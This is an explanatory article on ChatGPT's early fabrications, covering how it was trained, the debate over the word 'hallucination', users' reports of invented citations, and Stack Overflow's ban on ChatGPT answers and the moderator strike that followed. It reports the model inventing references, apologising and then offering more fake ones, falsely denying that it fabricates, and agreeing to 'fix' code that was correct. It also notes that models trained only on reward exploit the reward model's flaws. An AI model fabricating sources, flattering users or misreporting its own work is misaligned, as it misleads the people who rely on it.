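# ChatGPT's early fabrications and how the public met them, from November 2022 to mid-2023

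## What was ChatGPT at its launch, and what did OpenAI warn about?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", a trial release. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted users' feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Early users had it debug code, draft school essays, explain scientific ideas and write sitcom scripts. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT?*, it was not connected to the internet and had limited knowledge of anything after 2021. When a user asked for a fact or a supporting source, the model therefore composed a reply from what it had learned in training, without looking anything up.

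ChatGPT's audience grew very quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own records, reports that more than a million people had registered by 5 December. The investment bank UBS put the total at 57 million by the end of the month, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. For January, UBS estimated 100 million monthly users, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS made its estimates from outside OpenAI, whose records show more than 100 million *weekly* users after a full year. Weekly counts are lower than monthly ones, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other, but the January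 estimate is probably reliable only as an order of magnitude.

### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI trained ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions, but collected the data slightly differently. The launch post describes the steps but gives no quantities. The quantities for InstructGPT are public because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes the whole procedure.

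ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. After "The capital of France is", a decent model gives "Paris" a high probability and "purple" almost none. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions.

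That stage produces a base model, which continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, an older base model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. This is a sensible continuation, since a page with one writing exercise often has others.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Its first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both sides, with access to model-written suggestions. A trainer might type "Why is the sky blue?" as the user and then, as the assistant, write a short paragraph about scattered sunlight. The model practises predicting that paragraph, word by word, from the question. OpenAI mixed these dialogues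 with the older InstructGPT examples, which it had recast as conversations. Supervised fine-tuning for InstructGPT used only about 13,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors did both this work and the ranking.

Next, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them by quality. For a question about tides, a trainer might rank a clear explanation first, a muddled one second and an evasive one last. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, so a single ranking produces a lot of data.

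Those pairs train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. In the InstructGPT version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is one half. If A leads by 1, the chance is about 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer people chose, so a confident wrong guess is penalised far more than a hesitant one. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data about 70% of the time.

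The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times for ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model, because a model trained only to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's flaws.

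### What OpenAI told users

The first limitation OpenAI listed in its launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said this was hard to fix for three reasons, all related to training. It also said the model could claim not to know an answer, then get it right after the question was slightly reworded. When a question was ambiguous, the model usually guessed what the user meant, though OpenAI would have preferred it to ask.

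Most users presumably never read the post, but they did see three pop-up windows, whose wording is preserved in *ChatGPT Disclaimers*, a supplement to a journal article. In the first, OpenAI introduced the free research preview and warned that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" as well as offensive or biased content, and that it was "not intended to give advice". In the second, OpenAI said that its trainers might review conversations and that users should leave out anything sensitive. In the third, it asked for feedback. The start page behind the windows had three lists, headed examples, capabilities and limitations, which appear in a screenshot in Vincent's report for The Verge, *OpenAI's new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*. A Mashable reviewer found the warning about incorrect information on that page too, and quoted it in *The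 ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong*.

OpenAI gave the warning twice before users typed anything, but it was mild. "Occasionally" is vague, and by January Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) cited an expert who thought the model made things up 15% to 20% of the time. The pop-ups didn't advise people to check what they read or mention that the model might invent a source. OpenAI does recommend checking answers for accuracy on its help page, but it has revised that page since the launch, so the advice may have been added later. The pop-ups also didn't mention the model's tone. OpenAI now warns in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that the model may express high confidence even in incorrect answers. In 2022 the closest it came to this was the phrase "plausible-sounding" in a blog post.

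In the same post, OpenAI also argued that its models were improving. As evidence, it compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and said that Columbus had come in 2015, was very excited to be there and enjoyed his time. ChatGPT first said that Columbus died in 1506 and so could not have made the trip. It then described what might have surprised him, making clear that this was pretend.

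InstructGPT was already known to accept false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state. They suspected that too few of their training prompts contained false premises, and thought that deliberately collecting trick questions could greatly reduce the problem. The Columbus pair suggests that a remedy of this kind had worked, but OpenAI chose the pair, and the post has no count of how often ChatGPT caught such premises. More importantly, a model that has read about Columbus can spot the error in a question about him in 2015, whereas a request for three papers on an obscure topic is reasonable and contains no false premise to catch.

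### Names for a false answer

The experts who recommend socks are a *fabrication*, which is invented content that appears as fact in a model's output. One kind is the *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist. A *citation error* is less serious because the work exists and a patient reader can still find it, even though a detail such as the year or page number is wrong.

*Abstention* means saying "I don't know", or declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues tried a version of it by instructing their models to reply "I have no comment" when not certain of the correct answer. With that instruction, the InstructGPT models tended to be truthful and uninformative, and GPT-3 was not as good at this.

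*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster can still be wrong often, but listeners know how much to rely on each forecast. ChatGPT gave its users no percentages, so they had only its wording to judge how much to rely on an answer.

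The usual word for all this is "hallucination", which people have argued about ever since ChatGPT made it popular. Before ChatGPT, researchers on text generation used it fairly narrowly, for output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition quoted in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination in about this sense, on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The definition works well for a bad summary but rather badly for an invented journal article, because the user supplied no text for the model to be unfaithful to.

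After the launch, the word "hallucination" became more widely used and its meaning less precise. Axios explained it in January 2023 as "makes stuff up", and OpenAI's help page uses it in much the same way. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT's release, and little agreement among those it collected.

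In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the schizophrenia journal he edits, Emsley (2023) described using ChatGPT while planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic treatment. ChatGPT suggested that he look at the thalamus and, on request, supplied five references, some with the names of established researchers and reputable journals. The first was a real study, but it did not focus on the thalamus. He could not trace three of the other four by author, title or journal, and their digital identifiers led to unrelated papers. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the bad references, it apologised and gave him a "correct" one, which was also wrong, as was the next. When he asked about studies he knew well, including his own, some of the answers were plainly false.

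Emsley objected to calling ChatGPT's errors hallucinations, because hallucinations are false perceptions. He preferred "fabrications and falsifications", as the US Office of Research Integrity defines them. Fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification is changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. The two terms usefully distinguish papers that never existed from real papers whose findings ChatGPT misreported. But both are terms for misconduct, which suggests intent. Emsley recognized this and allowed that "confabulation" would be the better description if one assumes no malice.

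Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for the word "confabulation", which in psychiatry means producing a false memory with no intention to deceive. They reasoned that a language model has no sensory experience to get wrong, but it does rebuild information from learned patterns, sometimes badly. They conceded that fewer people know the term. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that both words come from psychiatry and liken the program to a person. The study on semantic entropy then gave "confabulation" a technical meaning: claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the same question may get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This definition excludes a misconception that the model absorbed from bad training data and repeats every time.

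Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* suggests the term "bullshit", arguing that ChatGPT produces convincing humanlike text with no regard for truth, even when the text happens to be true. In 2026, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* still found no universally accepted definition of "hallucination".

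Much of this dispute is about causes. Each of the rival words implies a theory of what goes on inside the model, or of what the model is aiming at, and those theories are hard to settle. "Fabrication" needs no such theory if it is used to describe the output and not as an accusation. For example, anyone can check whether a paper exists by searching a library catalogue.

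## What did the first users catch it inventing?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried ChatGPT a few hours after OpenAI announced it. His daughter was preparing to play the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a defence witness in a classroom trial of Napoleon, and he gave the chatbot her question. The answer, which he reproduced in Stratechery's *AI Homework*, was confident, cited Hobbes's own work and presented him as a believer in checks and balances. Hobbes believed nearly the opposite, that a monarch should hold absolute power. John Locke and later Montesquieu made the case for dividing power. Thompson saw the mistake because he already knew the history, but his daughter, who needed help with it, might well have used the answer in class.

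Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up, to test whether it could tell what exists from what doesn't. According to NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, the answer was so specific and had so many citations that she checked whether the phenomenon was real after all. The citations named well-known physicists, but the publications did not exist.

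Other users came across fabrications by accident. In early December, msravi, a member of the programmers' forum Hacker News, described in *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* asking ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists, after Google had turned up little. ChatGPT supplied five titles, each with an author and a web link, and msravi was "pretty surprised and happy". But the links failed, with one leading to a paper on grain mixes for subgrade layers, the ground beneath a road or railway. The supposed authors' online publication lists didn't include the titles either. By msravi's account, all five references were made up.

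David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. It answered with *A Theory of Economic History* by Douglass North and Robert Thomas. According to ChatGPT, this was a 1969 article from the *Journal of Economic History* with over 30,000 citations. No such paper exists, as a column in the NZ Herald (2023) explains. North and Thomas are plausible authors, since North won a Nobel prize and the two men did write a book together. But an economist had good reason to be suspicious, because a paper with 30,000 citations ought to be famous.

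In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, the publishing consultant Phil Davis (2023) describes asking ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, a question he had followed since graduate school. ChatGPT replied that they can, and that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found 9% more citations for tweeted articles. Davis had never heard of the study. He searched the literature and the association's press releases for 20 minutes, then wrote to an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who didn't know of it either. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it apologized and replied that it could find no such study. He then asked how the mistake had happened, and it replied that its training data stopped in 2021, which might explain why it missed a study but not why it invented one.

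In January the economist Joy Buchanan and the graduate student Will Hickman (2023), in *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, reported a more confusing mix of real, garbled and invented references. When they asked how experimental economists measure attitudes to risk, ChatGPT gave four references. One looked relevant, one was a real paper on a different subject, one got the details of a real 1964 paper wrong, and one seemed to be a garbled version of a well-known study of markets, under the wrong author's name. On a narrower question about perishable assets and price bubbles, it cited two papers that did not exist. After Buchanan and Hickman pointed this out, its next reply contained an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and two more that did not exist. Yet when they asked for a summary of behavioural economics, it cited two classic works correctly.

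### Which errors a layperson could notice

Failures of arithmetic and logic were the easiest to notice, because the question usually contained everything a layperson needed to check the answer. Thompson gave ChatGPT the sum 4,839 + 3,948 − 45, which comes to 8,742, and got a wrong figure, although the model had just listed the first ten prime numbers correctly. One of Davis's readers asked for the chance that two fair coins land on the same side and got 25%. Two of the four equally likely outcomes match, so the answer is one half. Axios quoted the claim that "it takes 9 women 1 month to make a baby". The newsletter item *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* mentions a puzzle about family relationships that ChatGPT declared impossible to solve, even though the family had only three members. The review *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong* describes a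 test with the old riddle about ferrying animals across a river. ChatGPT's solution left the fox alone with the chicken, and one human became two along the way.

Spotting a false fact took outside knowledge, although sometimes very little. The same reviewer asked for an animal whose common name is also its scientific name, such as *Boa constrictor*. ChatGPT offered *Pan troglodytes* and explained in the same answer that this means the chimpanzee, so anyone could see the mistake. Users needed to know more to notice that it had put the Royal Marines of the Napoleonic Wars in dark blue, when they wore red, or had answered "Guatemala" to a geography question where the right answer was Honduras. ChatGPT had done well on simple questions about capitals or the heights of mountains, but it made mistakes when the reviewer made the question more complicated. A user who had checked only a few easy answers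 would have wrongly concluded that it was reliable on harder questions too.

Metz (2022) reported in *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* that Aaron Margolis, a data scientist, had ChatGPT chat as Mark Twain, and it said that the frog in the title of one of Twain's stories could talk. The frog can't talk, but anyone who hadn't read the story would probably believe it could, since talking animals are plausible in a comic tale. The technology analyst Benedict Evans asked for his own biography and, as VentureBeat reported, called the result "plausible, almost entirely untrue". Evans could see this at a glance, but hardly anyone else could. Most such facts are easy to look up, but readers need a reason to doubt them first, and nothing in the fluent prose prompted that doubt.

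Errors were even harder to notice when ChatGPT accepted a false premise, because the user had supplied the error. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Metz that the company's training method let the model challenge an incorrect premise. It did so with OpenAI's Columbus question, but not with Kubacka's. Her question was harder, since no book would have had reason to say that the cycloidal inverted electromagnon doesn't exist. Someone who believed a bogus term was real would have received an explanation of it and a reading list.

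The programmer ncallaway, posting in msravi's thread, showed that ChatGPT could also accept a false premise introduced partway through a conversation. ChatGPT had written a short function to merge two sorted lists, and it passed the one test ncallaway ran. The programmer then said one of its conditions was wrong, though as far as they knew it was correct. ChatGPT agreed, described the bug and produced a "corrected" version identical to the first.

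Davis wrote that the apology, which many users reported, turned ChatGPT's statement from careless talk into a lie, because it amounted to admitting the fabrication. Kubacka and several others answered in the comments that the program has no notion of truth and therefore cannot lie, and that the apology is more generated text, of the kind people write when someone disputes a claim. The identical code is good evidence for their view. If ChatGPT apologizes for errors it hasn't made, users can learn very little from an apology about what the model had stored. Another of Davis's readers found that several papers ChatGPT had cited didn't exist, but when he asked whether it had made them up, it replied that it never does that. Asking ChatGPT about its own answers was therefore a poor way to check them.

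Users had to search to confirm that a source was invented, and expertise mostly helped by making them suspicious. A dead link can expose a fake quickly, but showing that a study does not exist anywhere takes longer, which is why Davis ended up writing to an editor. The people in these stories were able to notice the errors because they were a physicist, economists and a specialist in citations, all asking about subjects they knew. Fabrications that reached non-experts are therefore largely missing from the record. The record is also biased the other way, because people post surprising failures rather than correct answers. These anecdotes establish what kinds of error occurred, but they don't establish how common any of them was.

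### The "bullshit" criticism

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his student Sayash Kapoor set out the general complaint on 6 December in Normal Tech's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar cares about the truth and wants to hide it, while a bullshitter wants to persuade and doesn't care whether what he says is true. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, and OpenAI had acknowledged that one stage of ChatGPT's training had no source of truth. Narayanan later told The Markup, in *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023), that he and Kapoor meant the word in a fairly precise sense and not as an insult.

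They had tried some basic questions about information security, and most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. They concluded that users can't tell when ChatGPT is wrong unless they already know the answer. This made it a bad tool for learning or for health questions, where people ask because they don't know. They also suspected that newer models would become more convincing as fast as they became more accurate, so even experts would find the errors harder to spot. Because the model could imitate a lecture note or an academic paper on request, readers could no longer judge a text by its form, as the programming site Stack Overflow had found within days. VentureBeat reported that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point about using such models for search and called them "not fit" for the job.

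The claim about what users can tell is too broad. It holds for Hobbes and for the AAAS study, but a person who doesn't know the sum of three numbers can still add them up. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention research in which a language model did far better than chance when asked to judge its own proposed answers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a system wholly indifferent to truth. Their argument is stronger as a description of what the training aimed at than as a claim about what the model learned.

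The essay's full title continues "But it can still be amazingly useful", and it names three kinds of task where the problem hardly matters. In debugging, a programmer can usually confirm a bug once ChatGPT points it out. In fiction, truth is irrelevant. In translation, the training data probably contains enough parallel text to act as a source of truth. One of the programmers on Hacker News was using ChatGPT to learn the language Rust. Most of the answers contained some small error, but he could test whatever looked suspicious with a compiler, and he thought the errors kept him alert. Thompson similarly wrote that people should act as the machine's editor rather than its interrogator.

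Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more enthusiastic. He told NPR to think of ChatGPT as an "omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you". On the day the essay appeared, he replied in a tweet that he had shown the system to a law-firm partner, a fund operator, an educator and a game designer, all of whom saw uses right away despite its limits. Upcarta's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful* (2022) reproduces the tweet.

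Mollick was right about demand. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, and the growth in ChatGPT's audience soon showed that they were too cautious. But the defence depends on people checking, and there was already a sign that they might not do it well. The technology site CNET had published as many as 75 articles written with generative AI tools. It claimed that editors had rigorously fact-checked them, but some contained errors that Narayanan thought a human writer would most likely not have made. He told The Markup that he blamed practical pressures, not malice. References pose a further problem because many readers treat them as proof that somebody has already done the checking, even though they are easy to check in principle.

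### Why similar faults sank Galactica

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta opened a public demonstration of another language model, Galactica. Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers and, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), promised that it could summarise the academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia-style articles. Users soon got it to write serious dissertations on land squid and on the health benefits of eating ground glass. Researchers protested that it produced false information in a confident tone and attached partly made-up citations, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November but left the model's code available.

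On the evidence of Kubacka and the others, ChatGPT had much the same faults as Galactica. Thompson attributed its success to being free and easy to use. That explains the contrast with GPT-3, which most people had only read about, but Galactica's demonstration was also open to the public. The two products' different purposes seem a better explanation. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, accuracy is the whole point, so an invented citation defeated its purpose. People used ChatGPT for raps, jokes and a letter from Santa Claus, and a user who got a false answer about Hobbes could get a good poem a minute later.

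The audiences probably differed too. A model for scientists attracts scientists, who can recognise nonsense in their own field and care about citations. Many of ChatGPT's first million users asked for things they couldn't check or didn't need to. No one has tested either explanation, and they are hard to separate.

The companies also reacted differently. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that Meta withdrew its demonstration and that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained about the public's response. OpenAI had asked for feedback from the start, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. That made each new fabrication look like feedback. Some critics accepted this approach. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told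 NPR that the answers could be impressive and "just dead wrong", but that he was still glad the system was public because hiding the problems would not solve them.

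## Why did Stack Overflow ban ChatGPT's answers, and what did the ban do?

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, unpaid. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites that together attract over 100 million visitors a month, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025). Answers stay online, so someone with the same problem may find one years later. ChatGPT's errors did a different kind of harm here because visitors would assume that a programmer had written the answers, whereas Thompson and Kubacka knew they were reading a chatbot's.

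The site relies on votes to separate good answers from bad ones. Readers vote an answer up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Each upvote on an answer earns its author ten points of reputation. As users gain reputation, they can first flag and edit posts, and later close or delete them by agreement with others. Users also elect a few volunteer moderators, who can act alone and handle the complicated cases. The company behind the network pays community managers to mediate between it and the users, but it depends on unpaid people to read new posts.

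This system worked partly because long answers used to take time to write, so few people wrote them on subjects they didn't understand. With ChatGPT, anyone could paste in a stranger's question and post the reply. Some people were probably just trying out the new tool. Others may have wanted the points; a programmer on another forum worried that people and bots would use such answers to build up trusted accounts and then send spam from them.

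On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, the moderators posted *Temporary policy: ChatGPT is banned* on Meta Stack Overflow, where users discuss the site's rules. They would make a final ruling after consulting the community, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Answers Temporarily Banned on Coding Site Stack Overflow*.

### The moderators' argument

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) copied the central paragraph of the policy onto his blog on 6 December. The moderators' first point was that ChatGPT's answers "have a high rate of being incorrect". They gave no figure, and researchers measured the rate only later. But a high error rate alone would not have justified a special rule, since users could already downvote wrong answers.

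They also said that the wrong answers "typically look like they might be good". Suppose someone asks how to remove duplicates from a list in the programming language Python while keeping the remaining items in order. A plausible reply is to convert the list to a set, which cannot hold duplicates, and then back to a list. This correctly turns 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3. But a set doesn't keep the order, so 3, 1, 3, 2 will usually become 1, 2, 3 as well, instead of 3, 1, 2. The code is short, it runs, and it passes the first test most people would try. Someone who knows how Python handles sets will see the fault immediately, but the person who asked probably won't.

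The moderators also said that ChatGPT's answers were very easy to produce, and that many users were posting them "without the expertise or willingness to verify" that they were correct. The site already had thousands of these answers, and spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. The moderators said the volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who did this work.

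Some made-up but reasonable numbers illustrate how ChatGPT shifted the work from writing answers to checking them. If a person needs 20 minutes to write an answer by hand and a qualified reader needs 10 minutes to check it, 3,000 answers take 1,000 hours to write and 500 hours to check. If getting an answer from ChatGPT and posting it takes one minute, people can post 3,000 answers in 50 hours, but checking them still takes 500 hours, ten times as long. If each volunteer gives half an hour a day, checking this one batch takes 1,000 volunteers a full day's contribution.

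The volunteers could still have come out ahead if enough of the answers were right. Let *p* be the share of ChatGPT's answers that are correct, *c* the minutes needed to check one, and *w* the minutes an expert needs to write one from scratch. Finding one correct answer in the pile takes *c*/*p* minutes on average. This beats writing it only if

*p* > *c*/*w*

With the numbers above, ChatGPT would have to be right more than half the time for checking its answers to save any expert labour. If checking takes only two minutes, the threshold falls to one in ten. This is why the Rust learner on Hacker News, who could check answers with his compiler, could benefit from an error-prone chatbot. The calculation also favours ChatGPT because it assumes that the checkers catch every mistake, when a wrong answer that gets through wastes the time of every later reader who tries it.

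### Why good answers were no defence

The moderators threatened sanctions against anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the policy appeared, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes this threat. It can seem harsh at first, because a correct answer helps the person who asked no matter who or what wrote it.

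The rule makes sense because an exemption for correct answers would have forced the moderators to decide whether each answer was correct, and they could no longer keep up with that work. An exemption would also have rewarded people for posting answers they hadn't checked. Somebody could have posted 50, kept the points for those that turned out well, and left the volunteers to remove the rest. Because the ban covered all of ChatGPT's answers, the moderators only had to judge whether ChatGPT had written them.

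The rule hurt careful users. A programmer who asked ChatGPT for a draft, ran the code, fixed it and posted the result broke the rule despite having done the checking that the moderators wanted. People with questions could still get ChatGPT's answers, since it was free and they could ask it directly, knowing where the answers came from.

### Objections to a ban

Humans post wrong answers too, and Stack Overflow had always left those to the voters. Users of Python's official forum discussed whether to copy the ban in the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, which included the option of judging AI answers case by case, like unhelpful answers from people. A popular reply was that ChatGPT is unsuitable for anything to do with code because "it has no concept of correctness". That isn't a very good reason, because a function can sort a list correctly even if its author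 has no concept of sorting.

The volume of posts gave the Stack Overflow moderators a better argument. Voting deals well with bad answers if they arrive slowly enough for qualified people to review them. It also works better when bad answers are easy to recognize. A beginner's wrong answer is often short or clumsy, but ChatGPT wrote its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so voters in a hurry could easily upvote them.

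Stack Overflow also limited how fast people could post. One could prefer this to a ban because it doesn't require judging whether ChatGPT wrote an answer. The site had required users with fewer than 125 reputation points to wait 3 minutes between answers, and it raised the wait to 30 minutes. This cut the most a new account could post from 20 answers an hour to two. If each answer took 10 minutes to check, one account could create at most 20 minutes of checking an hour, down from 200.

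But the limit could not replace the ban. According to the policy, a large number of people were posting these answers, and a limit on each account wouldn't stop a thousand people from posting three answers each. The limit also didn't apply to anyone above 125 points, roughly a dozen upvotes, and it slowed down honest newcomers who knew the answers to several questions.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can prove that ChatGPT wrote a given text. AI detectors miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some human writing. When AI answers are rare, even a detector that sounds accurate can flag more human answers than AI ones. For example, if ChatGPT wrote 40 of 1,000 answers, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 36 AI answers and 48 human ones.

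Stack Overflow's moderators knew about this problem. One of them, posting as user162327 on Server Fault, another site in the network, wrote that detectors had been "plainly obvious" failures since about the second week and that most or all of the moderators gave them no weight. Moderators can also look at an account's activity. If an account posts long, polished answers about four unrelated programming languages within an hour, that is fairly strong evidence of ChatGPT use, and a detector that reads one text at a time would miss it. It still isn't proof, and moderators rarely learn afterwards whether they were right. They accepted some risk of punishing an innocent person, but how often that happened is hard to say.

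### From a temporary rule to a strike

Stack Overflow kept its ban, and other sites in the network made their own decisions. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that Stack Overflow declared a ban but soon left the matter to the volunteers who run the individual sites. A later contributor to the Python thread, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, wrote that a network-wide ban had never existed and that each site had discussed the question separately. The second account fits better with what happened next, because the sites announced bans at different times and 18 had one by April 2023.

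The company then tried to restrict how moderators enforced such bans. Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They report that the company privately asked moderators on 29 May 2023 to stop flagging AI content, then published a conflicting policy the next day. In the public post, a staff member asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before a moderator suspended anyone for AI writing. IT Brew reported that the company argued existing detectors were demonstrably inaccurate and moderators' intuition was not good enough either.

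Users voted the post down at least 283 times, according to Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*. Moderators organised in a private chat group from 1 June, and on 5 June they and many other contributors announced a strike. In an open letter, they called the new policy "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content" and said it would let false information and plagiarism spread across the network. They also objected that the private instructions went further than the public ones, and that moderators weren't allowed to reveal the private ones.

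The company was right about detectors, and their faults were a good reason not to suspend people just because a program had flagged their posts. But Stack Overflow's moderators said they weren't doing that. By user162327's account, the private rules stopped them from removing AI content in all but the narrowest circumstances, however they had identified it. To justify that, the company needed evidence about the moderators' own judgement, which the detectors' faults did little to provide. The moderators were asking for trust without an independent test to show that their judgement was reliable, and the company had legitimate reasons to worry about users whom moderators had suspended by mistake.

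Trust between the company and its volunteers was already poor. The title of *AI Didn't Start the Fire* refers to grievances that went back at least to 2019, when the company dismissed a volunteer moderator in what users came to call the "Monica incident". Wu and colleagues concluded that the moderators and contributors were also protesting against the company making rules without them. The chief executive made things worse on 7 June by pushing to shut down the data dump, a free download of the network's posts. Contributors saw this as a betrayal of the principle that the knowledge they had donated should be free.

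The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. Some dissatisfied contributors moved to rival sites such as Codidact and TopAnswers or made their own archives of the network's content. The ban was still in force on Stack Overflow when the company began to test an "Answer Assistant" on other sites in the network, as DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported. The assistant drafts an answer with AI and keeps it hidden until community members have verified and edited it. The company planned to begin only on sites whose moderators agreed to take part. People still have to check the drafts, so the assistant saves them time only where its answers are accurate enough or easy enough to test. English Language & Usage, which had also adopted a ban after ChatGPT's launch, still had its announcement online in February 2026.

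The company also announced a partnership with OpenAI under which the site's posts would help to train ChatGPT. Many users deleted or altered their answers in protest, and moderators suspended some of them for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. The ban on ChatGPT's answers probably made the site's posts more valuable as training material, since it kept some of the model's mistakes out of them.

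### What happened to the site

Activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT came out. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the fall at 25%, according to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* (2024), a summary of their work by the research centre HUN-REN KRTK. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the chatbot was less useful. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated that daily visits fell by about 12%. The number of questions about widely used languages such as Python fell substantially, but the number about more complicated frameworks, where the answer depends on the rest of a project, hardly changed.

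Xue, Wang and colleagues found in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that the effects were stronger among inexperienced users, and that Stack Overflow kept fewer members and attracted fewer new ones. This makes sense, because a beginner with a common problem could now get a reply in seconds without risking a downvote.

None of this shows what the ban itself did, because Stack Overflow adopted it only five days after ChatGPT launched. Almost everything that happened on the site afterwards took place under both ChatGPT and the ban. If questions dropped, programmers may have gone to ChatGPT, or the ban may have put them off, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that was equally affected by ChatGPT but had no ban.

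In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan (2023) compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison forum from the change on Stack Overflow over the same period. Relative to AskProgramming, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone after the ban, and they received more upvotes. But there were fewer questions and answers, and apparently fewer first-time contributors.

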